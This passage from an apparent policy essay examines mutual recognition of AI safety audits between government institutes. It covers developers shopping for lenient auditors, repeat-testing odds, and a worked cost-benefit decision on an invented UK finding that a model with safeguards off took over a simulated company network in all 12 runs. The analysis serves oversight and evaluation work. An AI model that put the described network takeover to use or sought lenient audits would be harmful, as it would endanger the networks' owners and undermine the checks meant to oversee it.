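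The plan has two advantages. The central body needs to examine perhaps a few dozen regulators rather than thousands of products, and the threat of losing trade gives countries a reason to comply. Scholefield and colleagues propose a stronger treaty, under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development of a model with unacceptable risks.

The main objection to any kind of recognition is that developers will choose the most lenient auditor. If ten institutes accept each other's audits, a developer needs to satisfy only one. A country that wants AI companies to invest there has a reason to audit them leniently, and the other countries then accept its low standards when they accept its audits. In MDSAP, manufacturers already choose and pay their own auditors. Government institutes don't compete for fees in this way, but they may compete for early access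 to models.

Peer review, which defenders of recognition can cite as a safeguard, is meant to catch a lenient auditor before it does much harm. Among governments, it is likely to be less strict than the oversight *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for private firms, in which an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. MDSAP's rules, for instance, let the full members expel an observer or affiliate if they all agree, but include no procedure for expelling a full member. An AI arrangement should at least let members suspend recognition of one kind of test without the consent of the institute that runs it.

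Results from repeat testing are harder to dismiss politely because they are numerical. Suppose a lenient institute supports 20 claims a year, of which four are false. The other members pick five of the 20 at random and repeat those audits, and each repeat has a 90% chance of exposing a false claim. They have about a 67% chance of catching at least one false claim in the first year, and about an 89% chance over two years. Most false claims would still get through at first, so repeat testing is mainly useful for identifying the lenient institute.

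Repeating part of an audit requires access to the model, which a developer that had looked for a lenient institute would be reluctant to give. The institutes could solve this by agreeing in advance to recognize an audit only if the developer has consented to let another institute, chosen at random, repeat part of it. Without that consent, other institutes could still read the audit, but they would not accept it in place of a test.

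Forum shopping, where a developer picks the easiest auditor available, mainly makes favourable findings less reliable. If the developer still fails, other institutes have good reason to believe the result. They should be a little more careful when the auditor's government has a commercial or political interest in the developer's failure.

### Accept, repeat or reject: a worked decision

Suppose that in January 2027 the Canadian institute receives the Zero Energy claim record described earlier, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company's research network in all 12 runs. One ministry wants advice on whether to warn electricity companies, and another wants to know whether government programmers can safely use the public version of the model.

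Britain and Canada are working towards recognising each other's security practices, but nothing obliges Canada to accept this result. The Canadian institute first goes through the comparability checks and notes how much access the British testers had. It then takes the record apart:

| Part of the audit | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards off, the model can take over this network | Accept | Twelve successes, and the claim needs only one |
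| A typical run costs about $168 | Accept as a rough guide | The cost could differ greatly on another network |
| The released model has the same ability | Repeat a small part | The British institute tested a pre-release version |
| The model can break in from outside | Reject as unsupported | A router error let it skip that step |
| The model would beat a company's security team | Reject as unsupported | Nobody was defending the network |
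| The public version refuses to help attackers | Run a new test, in English and French | The safeguards were off, so the audit contains no evidence on this |

"Reject" here means the Canadian institute won't use the audit to support that statement. A rejection doesn't accuse the British institute of a mistake, since the record contains none of the claims in the rejected rows.

Before it accepts the first row, the Canadian institute asks to compare the password hashes from two runs with the correct hash, which takes an afternoon. In this record's invented history, the British institute had saved only "pass" or "fail", so the request would have exposed the problem eight months before the finding was withdrawn.

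Whether to pay for a full repeat depends on what a mistake would cost. A repeat is worthwhile when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the borrowed finding is wrong, d is the chance that a repeat would reveal this, L is the loss from acting on a wrong finding, and C is the cost of the repeat. For the warning, the institute might guess that p is 5%, d is 80% and L is $200,000 in wasted precautions. The expected saving is $8,000, while rebuilding the network might cost $500,000. It should accept the finding and issue the warning.

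For the decision about government programmers, by contrast, a proper test of the safeguards would be worth its cost. If the ministry approved the model simply because Britain had audited it, p might be 20% and L might be $20 million. With the same d, the expected saving from the test is $3.2 million, and the test might cost $30,000. These figures are invented, and p is little more than a guess, but the test would still be worth its cost if p were 100 times smaller.

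The Canadian institute should then publish what it has accepted and for what purpose: "We rely on the UK finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off, can take over an undefended network of this type. We have not relied on it to judge the public version." The UK institute remains responsible for the measurement and the Canadian institute for the warning. The acceptance should lapse at the review due in March, or earlier if the UK record changes status.
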